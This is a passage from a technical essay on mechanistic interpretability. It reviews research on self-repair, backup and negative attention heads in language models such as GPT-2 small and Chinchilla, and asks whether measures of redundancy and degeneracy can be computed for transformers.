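Wang and colleagues had suggested that backups might result from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a language model trained without dropout, a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts.

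The researchers expected the total effect of removing a layer to be at least as large as its direct effect, because the removal could also disrupt later layers. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when it lost one.

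In the intact model, the late MLP layers tended to lower the logit of the most likely token. When an attention layer that promoted this token was removed, they lowered it less.

McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to show how both responses can hide a removal. An input u sets the value of a component x, and in the intact network x = u. The output is

y = x + f(x, u),

where f is the contribution of a later component. Removing x means setting it to zero. The output stays the same in either of these cases:

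- *Erasure:* f = −x.
- *Self-repair:* f = 0 if x = u, and f = u otherwise.

Suppose u is 3. With erasure, the output is 3 − 3 = 0 before the removal and 0 + 0 = 0 after it. With self-repair, the output is 3 + 0 = 3 before and 0 + 3 = 3 after. The removal doesn't change the output in either case, but only the network with self-repair preserves information about u. In the network with erasure, the later component was already cancelling x before the removal.

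In real models, later components erase only part of what an earlier one adds. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which an early component adds x to a logit and a later one subtracts 0.7x. Removing the early component also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3x instead of x. The calculated self-repair is therefore 0.7x, although no other component has taken over the early one's role.

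In the Chinchilla model, the two responses together made up for about 70% of what was lost when the removed layer was in the middle of the network, where the effect was strongest. The size of the compensation was most predictable at layer 23, where a linear fit to the layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance. But almost all of the compensation there came from MLPs erasing less, so the strongest statistical evidence for the Hydra effect does not show that other attention heads took over.

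### Heads that suppress a copied word

The negative name movers in GPT-2 small also suppress predictions made by earlier layers. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one of these heads, 10.7, on ordinary text and found that it had one main role. If earlier layers predict a word that has already occurred in the text, the head attends to that occurrence and lowers the word's logit. For example, earlier layers might continue "All's fair in love and" with "love". Suppressing "love" makes the correct word, "war", more likely.

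To estimate how much of the head's behaviour copy suppression explains, McDougall and colleagues deleted everything else the head does. They then measured how much the model's predictions changed and compared this with the effect of removing the head's direct contribution altogether. Copy suppression accounted for 76.9% of the effect.

On the IOI task, the name movers predict "Mary", which is already in the sentence, so the negative heads suppress it. Removing the name movers leaves less to suppress, so the negative heads lower the logit of "Mary" less. McDougall and colleagues measured how much each later head's contribution changed after this removal, as a share of the change for all later heads combined. The two negative heads accounted for 39%. If the same share held in Gong and colleagues' experiment, these two heads would explain about three-quarters of the compensation from outside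 the list of backups.

When the name mover heads copy a name, negative heads attend to it more and backup heads attend to it less. Removing the name movers therefore makes the negative heads suppress the name less and the backup heads copy it more. Both changes raise the logit difference, but only the backup heads help to write the answer.

It is less clear what the backup heads respond to. McDougall and colleagues removed the part of the name movers' output that directly raises the logit of the correct name, then fed the rest to the later heads. Most backups behaved much as before, so the signal they respond to must be mainly in the rest of the output. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports a related test on Pythia-410M, an openly available language model. Removing a set of retrieval heads entirely made selected backup heads contribute more, but removing only the retrieval heads' direct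 input to selected later heads did not. The response in that model therefore seems to depend on intermediate components.

### Rescaling what is left

Self-repair can occur even when no later attention head or MLP responds. Rushing and Nanda removed heads from the last layer of models in which attention and MLPs run in parallel, so only the final normalisation came after them. The logit of the correct token still fell by less than the head's direct effect.

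The number by which the normalisation divides the residual stream, S, is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head that points in the same direction as the rest of the stream therefore lowers it to a smaller value, S′. Rushing and Nanda's formula for a head with nothing else after it can be rearranged as

new logit = (S/S′) × (old logit − direct effect),

assuming that the head's replacement output has no direct effect of its own. For example, suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The new logit is 1.02 × 14.5 = 14.79, so removing the head costs 0.21 instead of 0.5. A 2% change in scale has hidden more than half of the loss.

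For one head of Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda examined the tokens where its direct effect was largest. S/S′ was greater than 1 on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, 99% when they replaced it with an average, and 100% when they replaced it with zero. Across many layers of several models, rescaling compensated for around 30% of a head's direct effect. They treat this figure only as a sign that the mechanism matters, because the percentages can be extreme and they had to cap them between 0 and 100.

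Rescaling can do little for the IOI task by itself. The name movers supply nearly all of the logit difference, so removing them would leave about 0.05, which rescaling would increase by only 2%. But rescaling can also enlarge other components' responses. To test for this, Gong and colleagues fixed the normalisation at its values from the intact model. The backups' importance still grew about 80% as much after the name movers were removed, so most of the growth isn't due to rescaling.

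Rushing and Nanda also looked for the individual neurons behind the MLPs' weaker erasure, which they call *anti-erasure*. On a given token, a few neurons usually did much of the repair. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons in each MLP layer, the most helpful neuron compensated for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. But the neurons responsible changed from one prompt to the next. In Pythia-160M, no neuron in the final layer was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens. Many other neurons changed slightly, some in each direction, and their effects largely cancelled out.

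### Repair is partial and uneven

Most of the early evidence came from narrow tasks, so Rushing and Nanda also measured self-repair on a million tokens of general text from Pythia-1B's training data. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the removed head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

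Many heads showed self-repair on average, but it was rarely complete and varied widely between tokens for the same head. Sometimes the compensation was larger than the loss, so removing the head raised the correct token's logit. For some heads with large direct effects, the size of the effect was not clearly related to the damage from removal. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

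Their definition also limits the results because it covers only direct effects on the next token, while many heads matter for the information they supply to later components. McGrath and colleagues faced the same limit and could not tell whether attention layer 20 replaced only layer 18's effect on the answer or also the information that layer 18 provided to the rest of the network.

### A response that was already there

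Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that later components are always reacting to earlier ones, and that an ablation only reveals this reaction rather than switching on a backup. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether simple statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the total effect on the verdict.

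Instead of deleting these neurons, Ahmad and colleagues varied their signal in steps. They set a neuron's *dose*, λ, to 1 for its normal value, −1 for its value on a matching statement with the opposite answer, and 0 for the midpoint. They then measured how much each later component supported the correct verdict. Between −1 and 1, most responses were close to a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ.

Here γ is how strongly the component reacts to the signal, and "own" is its contribution when the signal is neutral. If own is 1 and γ is −3, the component contributes −2 in the intact model, 1 at the midpoint and 4 when the signal is reversed. It follows the same rule throughout, although it seems to change from opponent to backup. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative γ a *counterweight*.

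Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that could respond followed the law, all as counterweights. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the responses checked for it.

Gong and colleagues' data fit this account. When they reduced the name movers' output in four equal steps, the size of the backups' output rose to 1.04, 1.08, 1.11 and 1.15 times its normal value. The increase was almost exactly linear, with no sign of a threshold at which the backups switch on.

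The same idea helps explain why different ablation methods give different results. In the earlier example of a head that writes 6 when the answer is Mary and 4 when it is John, the midpoint is 5. Replacing the output with 5 gives a dose of 0. Replacing it with 0 gives a dose of −5 when the answer is Mary, far beyond the −1 of a full reversal, and +5 when the answer is John. Setting the output to zero therefore sends an exaggerated signal for John in both cases instead of removing the signal.

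The law proposed by Ahmad and colleagues is better understood as a description of how components respond than as a mechanism, since copy suppression and backup copying could both follow a straight line over a limited range. Ahmad and colleagues present the law as the single explanation that Rushing and Nanda thought unlikely, but their evidence comes mainly from one task, with components chosen because they promote or suppress words related to truth. Three of the ten IOI heads also did not fit the law.

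The law shows how closely erasure and backup are related. In McGrath and colleagues' toy model, with u equal to 3, suppose the later component contributes f = a − x. If a is 0, it contributes −3 in the intact network and 0 after the removal, which is erasure. If a is 3, it contributes 0 and then 3, which is backup. Both components respond to x in the same way, but only the backup has another source of information about the answer, so only it can produce the answer when x is missing.

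### How far the evidence extends

The table gives the largest model in which each group of researchers tested the response to a removal or a changed signal.

| Work | Largest model | What they removed or changed |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-2 small, 124 million parameters | Three name-mover heads |
| McGrath and colleagues | Chinchilla family, 7 billion | Whole layers |
| Rushing and Nanda | Llama-7B | Single heads |
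| Gong and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Four induction heads, with ten others |
| Ahmad and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B | One or two neurons |

These are small models by the standards of late 2026. Ablation requires access to a model's internal workings, so outside researchers cannot run these tests on the leading closed models.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* also found self-repair in models from the Pythia, OPT and Llama families. When the researchers removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time, the backup response grew, while copy suppression weakened and had almost disappeared by the tenth removal. The amount removed varied across models, so these results don't show whether self-repair increases with model size.

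Gong and colleagues' test on eight models outside the GPT-2 family, from Pythia-160M to Llama-3.1-8B, was somewhat indirect. It concerned induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came next. In each model, they removed the four strongest induction heads together with ten others that their method selected as likely backups. On repeated sequences of random tokens, this did 1.9 to 22.5 times as much damage as removing the same four with ten randomly chosen heads.

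The result shows that the ten selected heads matter for copying, but they may have already mattered before the first four were removed. Removing heads chosen only for their importance in the intact model also did more damage than removing random ones in all eight models, and in three it did more damage than removing the suspected backups. Rushing and Nanda had noted, though only anecdotally, that induction heads did not seem to be repaired.

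Removing a large enough group of components can leave a model unable to compensate. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026; not the Wang of the IOI study) used only a model's weights to calculate how strongly each component's output matches what later components read. One group of closely connected heads contained all five of the model's induction heads and two of its three name movers. Ablating the group reduced the model's ability to copy from earlier text by 94.7%. The experiment shows that the remaining heads could not take over most of the copying, but it doesn't identify any backups.

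Other recent studies examine what is missed when components are removed one at a time. Gong and colleagues cite Donald Ye's *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) among the analyses in which ablating components together revealed redundancy that ablating them separately had not. They also describe a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, which found that standard methods can miss one of two paths when either path alone can produce the output.

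Evidence of self-repair comes from several model families, but evidence about individual backup heads is much narrower. According to Gong and colleagues, GPT-2 small's IOI circuit is still the only one with a documented list of backup heads that researchers can check a method against.

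## Whether backup heads are copies or different parts

GPT-2 small still ranks the right name above the wrong one after losing its three name-mover heads, but several mechanisms contribute to this and must be judged separately. Most of them fail the first step of the test, which requires each element to produce the output without relying on the other. Rescaling by the final normalisation, weaker erasure by MLP layers and weaker suppression by the two negative name movers all reduce the damage without doing the lost heads' job, so none of them is redundant or degenerate with the name movers.

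Whether a suppressing head counts as degenerate with the copying heads can depend on which output is measured. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) describes a negative head, 19.1, in GPT-2 medium, a larger model of the same family. It lowers the logit of the wrong name instead of the right one, and it depends on a mostly different set of heads than the heads that copy "Mary" do. Raising "Mary" and lowering "John" both increase the logit difference, so 19.1 and the copying heads could be degenerate with respect to that output. If the output is the logit of "Mary" alone, they don't share a function.

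Attention layer 20 in the Chinchilla model may have taken over part of layer 18's function, but we can't tell whether the two are copies or different parts without comparing how they work. Such comparisons exist for the backup heads in GPT-2 small.

### Eight backups, four ways of working

Wang and colleagues sorted the eight backup heads into four groups by what they attend to and what they write. The table also shows whether each head comes late enough in the network to respond when a name mover is removed.

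| Backup heads | What they do | Can respond to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10.1, 10.6, 10.10 | Resemble the name movers | Yes |
| 9.0 | Resembles the name movers | No |
| 10.2, 11.9 | Form a separate group | Yes |
| 11.2 | Attends more to the first "John" and favours "John" | Yes |
| 9.7 | Attends to the second "John" and writes against it | No |

Only three of the eight backup heads both work like name movers and can react to the loss of one. Head 9.7 helps in the most clearly different way, but it can't react to the loss. Head 11.2 is hard to classify because it favours "John", which should hurt the answer, yet it is listed among the heads that help after the removal.

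As groups, the name movers and the backups pass the first step. Gong and colleagues found that removing only the eight backups eliminates 0.30 of the logit difference, about as much as removing only the name movers, while removing both groups does far more damage. The model still chose the right name 71% of the time with both groups removed, so other components must also contribute.

The formula that Dean and colleagues used for pairs of yeast genes gives a rough idea of the overlap. The logit difference keeps 89% of its value without the name movers, 88% without the backups and 49% without either. If the losses were independent, about 79% would remain after both. The overlap is (0.79 − 0.49)/(1 − 0.49), or about 0.58 out of a possible 1. (The formula assumes that independent losses multiply, which is more natural for growth rates than for logits.)

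Individual backups are much weaker than individual name movers. In the intact model, an average name mover contributes 0.84 to the logit difference and an average backup contributes 0.07. The backup's contribution rises to 0.21 after the removal, so it takes about four backups to replace one name mover. Even identical copies can fail to cover for each other fully, as with the yeast histone genes, so this partial repair doesn't show that the backups are different parts.

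### The same form, with different weights

Comparing heads only by their structure and operations is too coarse to show whether backup heads are copies or different parts. All 144 heads in GPT-2 small have the same four kinds of matrices, of the same sizes, and perform the same operations with them, so they would all count as copies. That would include the negative heads, which push against the correct answer. The comparison also leaves out which layer a head is in, and two heads with identical weights could play different roles in different layers.

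At the finest grain, no two trained heads have exactly the same weights. That isn't enough to make them different parts, because different weights can do exactly the same thing. For example, doubling every number in the matrix that takes information into a head and halving every number in the matrix that writes it out changes half of the head's weights but not its behaviour.

Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, avoid this problem by comparing directions instead of numbers. The residual stream in GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, and each of a head's matrices reads from or writes to a 64-dimensional part of it, called a subspace. The projection kernel measures how far two such subspaces overlap:

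PK = Σ cos² θᵢ, with i running from 1 to 64.

The first angle, θ₁, is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. Each later θᵢ is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to those already matched. For example, two planes that cross at 60° share a line, so their angles are 0° and 60°, and their overlap is cos² 0° + cos² 60° = 1.25 out of a possible 2. Two heads that use the same 64 dimensions score 64. Random subspaces would score about 5.3, and pairs of heads in GPT-2 small average 7.65 when Yamagiwa and colleagues compare matrices of the same type.

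They then tested whether heads with the same role overlap more than other pairs. Each figure below is an AUC, the probability that a random pair of heads with the same role has a higher overlap score than a random pair without a shared role, so chance is 0.5. Queries and keys determine where a head attends, values determine what it takes from there, and outputs determine the directions in which it writes.

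| Group | Queries | Keys | Values | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.821 | 0.712 |
| 8 backups | 0.922 | 0.926 | 0.753 | 0.332 |
| 2 negative name movers | 0.952 | 0.985 | 0.994 | 0.997 |

The backups therefore have similar mechanisms for determining where they attend but write to different directions, which is the best evidence that they are different parts. Two heads can both raise the score of "Mary" relative to "John" while writing to mostly different directions, and their effects on other words would then differ.

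These scores are limited evidence because they compare backups with one another, not with the name movers. The list of backups also has 11.3 in place of 9.0 from the list above. Depth may explain some of the pattern, since heads within the same layer overlap more in queries and keys, and less in values and outputs, in later layers. It can't explain all of it, because the name movers and negative heads are also in late layers and score much higher for outputs. Another measure that Yamagiwa and colleagues tried gives the backups' outputs an AUC of 0.80, but it first rotates one matrix to fit the other, which removes the difference in direction that matters here.

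The two negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, have more similar outputs than 99.7% of the pairs they were compared with. They also do the same job and can compensate for each other. McDougall and colleagues explain that when 10.7 no longer suppresses a word, more of the prediction is left for 11.10 to suppress, and they attribute up to half of 10.7's indirect effect on the model's error to its influence on 11.10. So although the negative heads are not copies of the name movers, they may be the closest thing to a redundant pair in this circuit.

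### What a head attends to and copies

The most useful grain lies between architecture and weights. It describes a head by what it attends to and what it writes.

By this standard, the backups look much like weaker name movers. Gong and colleagues found that the backups gave the right name an average of 0.19 of their attention, compared with 0.03 for other heads. This attention, measured without any ablation, distinguishes the backups from other heads with an AUC of 0.96. But all the backups are in the last three layers, where many heads do similar things, and the AUC fell to 0.79 when they were compared only with other heads in those layers.

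Comparing how heads fire gives almost the same result. Gong and colleagues measured how closely the size of each head's output rose and fell with that of the name movers. This measure identified the backups with an AUC of 0.93 overall and 0.78 within the last three layers. But two heads can be active together without doing the same thing, and only three of the eight heads that fired most like the name movers were documented backups.

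In a stricter check, Gong and colleagues defined a family of heads by their attention to the right name and their copying score, which tests whether a head that reads a name makes the model more likely to output that name. They then ranked these heads by their direct contribution in the intact model, and the top three were exactly the three name movers. They excluded the other heads that contributed nearly as much as the weakest name mover, and the five weak heads that remained were their dormant name movers.

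As predicted, these five heads acted as backups. When the name movers were removed, the five heads' direct contribution rose by 0.187, compared with 0.047 for heads in the same layers that had mattered about as much in the intact model. A researcher who knew only how name movers work could therefore have found some of the backups without damaging the network. This would be surprising if backups generally worked differently from name movers.

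The description "attends to the right name and copies it" is still incomplete, since it fits heads whose contributions differ tenfold in the intact model. It omits, for example, that backups attend less to a name when a name mover copies it. McDougall and colleagues found this by multiplying the name movers' output matrices by the matrices that control attention in later heads. The calculation uses the model's weights, so the relationship isn't specific to a few prompts.

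This sensitivity distinguishes backups from the name movers in layer 9, which no other name mover can influence. It may come from a backup's position rather than its weights. Nobody knows whether head 9.6 would respond the same way if someone moved its weights to layer 11.

### Shared weaknesses

Whether the backups are copies matters because copies tend to fail together. The name movers and backups share at least one weakness, since both depend on the heads in layers 7 and 8 that steer attention away from "John". Yamagiwa and colleagues found that the output of head 8.10, one of these, overlaps strongly with the queries of name mover 9.6 and of backups 10.1 and 10.6. These connections were among the 20 strongest of their type, out of 9,504 pairs.

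The backups therefore did not prevent the much larger loss when Gong and colleagues removed the heads in layers 7 and 8. Removing those heads is like the tank of bad fuel in the boat comparison, which stops both engines.

Two parts can share a weakness without being copies. Sails and oars are both useless if the boat sinks, and the crab's two chewing circuits both need the neuron LG. But the shared weakness limits what the backup heads can protect against. They can replace the heads that write the answer, but not the heads that determine which name to write.

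### What backup heads do on other text

A backup passes the third step of the test only if it behaves differently from a name mover under the same change. There is little evidence from other kinds of text, and some of it suggests that the two are similar.

Yamagiwa and colleagues scored every head by how much it behaved like an induction head, using its attention on sequences of 100 random tokens, each repeated once. Backup head 10.1 scored 0.474, close to name movers 9.9 (0.458) and 9.6 (0.437). The third name mover, 10.0, and the other backups were not among the ten highest-scoring heads, so they all scored below 0.37. On this input, 10.1 resembles 9.9 and 9.6 more than 10.0 does.

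Another backup head, 10.6, may have a separate speciality, since many of the words that best fit its output directions are about politics. Yamagiwa and colleagues could not confirm that the head makes those words more likely. When they averaged the effects of heads over a large collection of web text, they found no meaningful pattern, probably because most passages had nothing to do with the words linked to each head.

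Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and all eight backups, then measured how much the model's predictions on unrelated text changed. The change was 0.09 on a scale where 0 means identical predictions, compared with 0.24 when they removed the name movers and eight random heads. The backups therefore seem to matter less than typical heads for ordinary text. But the random groups could include early heads, on which much of the network depends, and an average over general text could obscure a function that a backup performs only occasionally.

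Gong and colleagues report that even on the name task, the choice between the two names accounts for less than 1% of each backup's total effect on the output. This alone doesn't distinguish backups from name movers, which also do other things. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) infers a head's functions from its weights, and attributes many other relations between words to the three name movers and the two negative heads. It also gives a high name-copying score to head 8.11, which is on neither list, and suggests that such heads might copy names on other prompts or after other interventions. The ability to copy a name may be fairly common, and the task and the damage may determine which heads use it.

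Heads with the same general role can behave differently. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) lists possible roles for the heads in GPT-2 small, based on the patterns that best describe their outputs. It labels head 5.5 an induction head and head 5.1 a "long prefix" induction head. If those labels are right, both heads would continue a long repeated passage, but only 5.5 would respond when just a word or two had been repeated.

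Nobody appears to have run the equivalent test on a name mover and its backup. It would involve leaving only one of them working at a time and looking for sentences on which just one picks the right name. Gong and colleagues tried two other sentence patterns, and their method found the backups about as well as before. This shows the backups' role doesn't depend on one wording, but all three patterns pose the same task. The third step therefore remains untested, and the lack of an observed divergence so far is only weak evidence that the heads are copies.

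### A backup that waits

Neither redundancy nor degeneracy describes the order in which parts act. A spare tyre is a copy that does nothing until another tyre fails. The Space Shuttle's fifth computer was also a standby, but it ran different software from the other four. Philosophers of causation use the term "preemption" for cases like these, in which one part does the job and a backup would have done it otherwise.

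*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) defines *preemption* as a case where two routes could each produce an outcome, but one does so and prevents the other from operating. In *overdetermination*, both routes operate at once, as when two fatal shots are fired together. The paper's example of preemption is a woman whose loan application is refused because of her gender, before anyone checks her credit. Her gender caused the refusal, but changing it would not have changed the outcome, because the bank would then have refused her for her bad credit.

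The backups partly fit this pattern, since the name movers reduce the backups' attention to the name. Yamagiwa and colleagues also found strong overlap between the output of name mover 10.0 and the query of backup 11.2, through which 10.0 could affect 11.2.

The backup heads already contribute to the answer in the intact model, and their response grows gradually as the name movers weaken. The name movers can't preempt the two backups in layer 9. The group is best described as a case of partial preemption, in which both routes operate and one limits the other.

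*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that removing components one at a time will miss a preempted cause, such as a backup head, because removing it has little effect while the first cause is present. If the backup fully compensates for the loss of the first cause, the method will miss the first cause as well.

One remedy, which *A Computationally Feasible Framework* takes from Halpern's work, is to hold part of the situation fixed. In the loan example, this means asking what would have happened if the woman's gender had been different and the bank still hadn't checked her credit. Gong and colleagues' freezing experiment does the same by holding the backups at their normal outputs. Removing the name movers then causes a drop of 0.85 instead of 0.28. This gives a better measure of how much the name movers were doing, but it doesn't show whether the backups are copies of them,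 because neither a frozen copy nor a frozen different part would respond to the removal.

### Why training produces backups

If dropout caused backup heads, they would fall somewhere between Edelman and Gally's planned redundancy and unplanned degeneracy, because someone who trains a network with dropout makes parts of it fail on purpose but doesn't choose which parts will fill in. Dropout can't be the whole explanation, though, because self-repair also appears in the Chinchilla model, which was trained without dropout.

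McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression in the Pythia models, which were trained without dropout, though it was weaker than in GPT-2. Dropout may strengthen copy suppression, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of dropout because the Pythia models, unlike GPT-2, also use separate matrices to turn tokens into vectors and vectors into predictions.

A network trained without dropout gains nothing from a backup that never acts. A simplified version of an example from Gong and colleagues shows why. Let the output be

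z = q + (1 − q)b,

where q is 1 when the primary head works and 0 when it doesn't, and b is what the backup writes. While q is 1, z is 1 whatever the value of b. Training adjusts weights according to how small changes in them affect the error, and here changing b has no effect. A perfectly dormant backup could therefore not have learned its role from sentences on which the primary head already worked perfectly.

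Selection for a spare gene is also usually weak. In both evolution and training, a part that can compensate for another probably persists because it is useful while everything else works. GPT-2's backup heads are useful in this way, since they contribute to the answer even when the name mover heads are intact. They may also have learned to copy names early in training, before the name mover heads were reliable, or from other kinds of text.

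A more specific proposal, *iterative inference*, is that each layer improves the earlier layers' guess. On this view, a late head adds a name only to the extent that the guess still lacks it, so removing an earlier head leaves more to add. This would explain the gradual response and make repair part of the network's normal operation. It is less clear why some late heads would then lower the score of the right answer, and McDougall and colleagues noted that nobody had yet connected the idea to negative heads.

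For the negative heads, McDougall and colleagues consider other explanations, which they describe as speculative. Suppression could keep the model from becoming overconfident, or correct earlier heads that copy words too readily. If the second explanation is right, suppression should develop alongside or after copying. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) offers some support. It follows models through a stage of training when they choose between two names less accurately than chance. When accuracy is lowest, the head that will later suppress the repeated name does so only weakly. Its suppression becomes much stronger around the time that accuracy recovers.

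That head is useful in the fully trained model. Replacing its output with an average reduced the logit difference from 3.79 to 1.13 in a model with 160 million parameters, and from 3.23 to 1.63 in one with a billion. It suppresses the wrong name, whereas GPT-2 small's negative heads suppress the right one, so the two cases may have different origins. Still, neither case requires training to have prepared the model for the loss of a component. If a head corrects excessive copying, it will correct less when there is less copying, which produces self-repair as a by-product.

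Backup heads thus seem to arise unplanned, as Edelman and Gally would expect of degeneracy. But an unplanned backup can still be a copy, as a newly duplicated gene is. Duplicate genes start out identical and drift apart, while heads start with different random weights and may converge on the same function. A difference in weights between two heads is therefore weaker evidence that their functions differ than a difference in sequence is for two duplicate genes.

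### The verdict on the backup heads

Three heads, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10, resemble the name movers and can respond to their loss. They are best described as weaker versions of the same part. On this one task, they are redundant with the name movers when heads are compared by what they attend to and copy. They contribute less than the name movers, which also partly suppress them, but neither fact makes them a different kind of part. Head 9.0 also resembles a name mover, but its contribution doesn't change in response to their loss.

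The case for calling these heads degenerate rests mainly on their having different weights. If learned weights count as structure, the heads satisfy Edelman and Gally's definition, but so would any two trained heads that produced the same output. The low overlap in the backups' output directions is a more specific reason to suspect a difference. The evidence would be strong if someone found sentences where a backup still copies the right name and a name mover does not.

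Head 9.7 is a better candidate for degeneracy, because it favours the right answer by writing against the wrong one. But it cannot respond to the loss of a name mover, so it accounts for none of the active repair. Heads 10.2, 11.2 and 11.9 can respond and don't closely resemble the name movers. They may be the degenerate part of the backup system, but showing this would first require measuring how much of the answer each can supply alone.

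## Whether the measures can be computed for a transformer

R and D would quantify the overlap among the name-mover heads and their backups without requiring anyone to decide first which heads are copies. Nobody appears to have published a value of D for a transformer. The closest calculations are for the simulated visual cortex that Li and Li studied and the ten-node Boolean networks that Kocaoglu and Alexander studied.

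There are three obstacles to computing the measures for a transformer. It has an enormous number of subsets of heads, mutual information is hard to estimate from samples, and the result depends on the state of the heads that receive no noise. Sampling the subsets or working with fewer heads addresses the first problem, and choosing a suitable output makes estimation much easier. The third problem is harder to solve, because the state of the other heads can change the sign of R and D for the same pair of heads.

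### Too many subsets

GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 2^144 subsets (about 2.2 × 10^43), too many to evaluate one by one when computing D. Albert and colleagues raised this objection to D in 2011, noting that even 100 nodes can be divided into two groups in more than 10^30 ways.

R avoids the problem because it compares single heads with the whole set. For GPT-2 small, this requires 145 estimates, one for each of the 144 heads and one for all of them together.

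D uses only the average over subsets of each size, which a random sample can estimate. Suppose a researcher tests 100 random subsets at each size from 1 to 143, plus the whole set, for a total of 14,301 estimates. If the values for subsets of the same size have a standard deviation of 0.05 bits, each average will be off by about 0.005 bits and D by about 0.06 bits.

A more serious difficulty is that about half of these sizes involve adding noise to 72 or more heads at once, which would probably leave the model unable to produce sensible text. Paclet and Duprat warn that the system must still produce the same kind of behaviour after the noise is added. Otherwise, the result no longer describes the original configuration. D for all 144 heads would therefore largely describe a broken model.

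The three name mover heads and eight backup heads in GPT-2 small form only 2,048 subsets, few enough to test every one. The model usually still chooses the right name even when all eleven heads are removed.

### Estimating information in a deterministic network

Paclet and Duprat identify three assumptions behind the 1999 calculations that do not hold for their spinal model. These assumptions do not hold for a transformer either, but the calculations can be adapted in similar ways.

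| Assumption in 1999 | A transformer on one prompt | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| The system runs steadily, and its states over time supply the probabilities | A single pass through the layers has no steady state | Repeat the pass with many random draws of noise |
| The system is linear and its variables follow bell curves | Softmax and normalisation are nonlinear | Use estimators that assume no particular distribution |
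| Only the perturbed elements vary | The noise then determines the output completely | Add weaker noise elsewhere |

In a linear system with normally distributed variables, every entropy can be calculated from the variances and covariances. Without those assumptions, Paclet and Duprat suggest estimators based on the distances between neighbouring samples. The number of samples these need grows quickly with the number of dimensions. Each head writes to a 64-dimensional part of the residual stream, so eleven heads have 704 dimensions between them, and the model outputs 50,257 logits.

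Sorting the values into a few categories is of limited help. Li and Li used six categories for each population of neurons, but still used only three input populations and one output because too few samples make entropy estimates unreliable. Their four populations have 1,296 possible combinations. Eleven heads and one output, with six categories each, would have about 2.2 billion combinations.

Continuous noise causes a different problem, because a transformer given the same prompt and the same noise computes the same logits. If only the noise varies, the mutual information between the noise and a continuous output is infinite. An estimate from a finite sample will be finite, but it will keep growing as the sample gets larger.

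Paclet and Duprat therefore add weaker, residual noise to the parts that are not under test. Suppose the output is the sum of two parts, both with bell-curve noise. If the residual noise has a tenth of the spread of the main noise, the mutual information is 3.3 bits. If it has a hundredth, the mutual information is 6.6 bits, even though the circuit is the same. Paclet and Duprat so ask researchers to report the ratio of the two spreads and keep it constant.

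Residual noise only partly solves the problem, because R and D both include a term for noise in the whole system. For that term, no part is left to carry the residual noise, so the information about a continuous output is infinite again unless something outside the measured parts also varies.

Switching heads on and off at random, instead of adding continuous noise, creates the opposite problem. Each combination of heads will almost certainly produce a slightly different logit difference, even if only in the sixth decimal place. The exact logit difference would then identify which heads were on, so every subset of k heads would carry exactly k bits of information about it. R and D would both be zero, regardless of what the heads did.

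Both problems disappear if the output is a token drawn at random from the model's own probabilities. Let p be the distribution over tokens for one on-off combination of the heads in a subset S, and let p̄ be the average of these distributions over all the combinations. Then

MI^P(S; O) = H(p̄) − ⟨H(p)⟩,

where the angle brackets mean an average over the combinations. The model supplies every probability, so the calculation is exact for a given prompt and involves no estimate of a distribution. It works for a choice between two names and for the whole vocabulary.

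The prompt has to stay fixed during the calculation. Changing it affects both the heads and the answer, which would create mutual information between them that the heads did not cause. Researchers can average the results over prompts afterwards.

Paclet and Duprat also reduce the number of elements by grouping the spinal model's roughly fifty parameters into a few blocks, one for each pathway. Grouping can change the result. The earlier system of two pairs of exact copies had an R of 4. If each pair becomes one block, R falls to 0, because the blocks write to different output bits. If each block contains one member of each pair, R is still 4, because either block can write the whole output. Treating the name movers as one block and the backups as another would therefore measure the overlap between the two groups but not the overlap within them.

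### The state of the heads that receive no noise

In the 1999 procedure, the elements without noise stay constant, but they could be held at any value. In a transformer, the experimenter could let the other heads work normally or ablate them. For heads that back each other up, this choice can reverse the result.

Suppose either of two heads, A and B, can supply the answer, so the output is 1 if A or B is 1. Noise sets a head to 0 or 1 with equal probability.

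| Head without noise | A alone | B alone | Both | R | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held at 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.811 | −0.811 | −0.406 |
| Held at 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.811 | 1.189 | 0.594 |

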